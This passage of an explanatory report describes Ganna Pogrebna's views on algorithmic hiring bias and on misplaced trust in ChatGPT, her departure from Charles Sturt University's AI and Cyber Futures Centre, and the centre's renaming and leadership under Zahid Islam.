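Much of the interview is about bias. Pogrebna's team gave a hiring algorithm two versions of the same recorded job interview, one with a plain background and one with bookshelves. The algorithm rated the candidate higher in the version with bookshelves. Her first remedy was to find the source of such a bias and remove it, in this case by having every candidate use a plain background. She also advised companies to ask whether they needed an algorithm for the task.

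Her other main worry was misplaced trust. She gives half of her executive students real articles to summarise and the other half the titles of articles that do not exist. Most of them, she said, paste the title into ChatGPT and hand in the summary without checking it. Pogrebna thought people forgive software too easily, because a chatbot that gives false information gets another chance as soon as its developer announces a new version, while a person who breaks a promise loses their reputation.

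When Pogrebna spoke about AI risk, she mostly discussed these concerns, along with security and the exclusion of women and rural people. These differ from the problems of alignment, which is how to give advanced AI the goals its developers intend, and control, which is how to keep it in check if that fails. She described her work as making sure that algorithms reflect human values, which sounds close to alignment, and Charles Sturt University had announced a similar aim for the institute in 2022. But her examples were hiring software and customer research.

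At the end of the interview she remarked that many people see AI systems as "terminators" because they want to control the machines, and that they might gain more by collaborating with them. She was advising businesses on their attitude to technology and did not go on to discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control. The nuclear brief covers a narrower aspect of control, namely how people can keep authority over decisions in which AI assists. None of this shows what Pogrebna thinks about the alignment of advanced AI, or whether she considers it a serious problem.

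### Pogrebna's departure

According to Wikipedia, Pogrebna was executive director until August 2025, but the article it cites, published in Nature in October 2022, cannot support that date. Her professional profile is better evidence. It lists her as David Trimble Chair in Leadership and Organisational Transformation at Queen's University Belfast from September 2025, which would fit a departure in August. She was still director in April, when the nuclear brief appeared, and she writes in *About Ganna* that she held the post "until recently".

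The August date comes from Wikipedia and is consistent with Pogrebna's own account, but no announcement from either university confirms it. None of these sources gives a reason for the move.

Pogrebna continued the nuclear work afterwards, and in February 2026 she and Paul published a report on human bias in nuclear decisions. According to the European Leadership Network, the report highlights how human judgement and AI can reinforce each other's errors and so increase the risk.

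### The centre under Zahid Islam

Zahid Islam, a computer scientist already at Charles Sturt, became half-time director of the AI and Cyber Futures Centre on 21 January 2026. Islam writes in *Professor Zahid Islam* that he ran the university's Data Science and Engineering Research Unit from 2019 to 2023 and then became associate dean for research in the faculty of business, justice and behavioural sciences. The university had replaced a director from outside with one who had led some of the local data science the institute was supposed to build on. By mid-2026 he was also acting head of the computing school, according to Charles Sturt University's *Zahidul Islam*.

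The name probably changed from "Institute" to "Centre" between the middle of 2025 and Islam's appointment. The winter 2025 edition of Charles Sturt University's research bulletin, *Research communiqué* (2025), still uses "Institute". Older web pages are less reliable evidence. For example, the September 2024 announcement about digital twins calls the body a "Centre" but abbreviates it to "AICFI", where the final I stands for "Institute", which suggests that somebody changed the name on the page later. The university's institutes for agriculture and rural health kept their titles, but the AICF's new title does not by itself show that it lost staff or money.

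The centre kept at least three programmes from Pogrebna's time: farming and environmental data, digital health, and supply chains. Charles Sturt University now summarises the centre's purpose as building "secure, sustainable, responsible, and inclusive technology", and has kept the longer statement of regional aims under the new name. Cybersecurity also remained part of the university's wider plans. In November 2025, *The research showcase* (Charles Sturt University, 2025) included "cyber secure, innovative and connected regional communities" as one of five research themes.

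Islam's first prominent public statement of 2026 was a lecture called "The illusion of friendship: Why generative AI demands ethical vigilance". By the previous winter, months before he became director, the university had booked him for 25 March, so it did not plan the lecture as a statement of the centre's direction. According to Charles Sturt University's *Research communiqué* (2026), he explained how tools such as ChatGPT produce human-like responses, why users may become emotionally attached to them, and what this means for trust and decision-making.

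Pogrebna had discussed a similar problem with Dawson, who asked whether developers should make AI systems less like people. She thought the problem was mainly how people perceive machines, and was optimistic that people would learn to recognise AI systems with experience, as they had with automated phone lines. Experience may help someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but it is less likely to help someone who knows the chatbot is a program and has become attached to it anyway.
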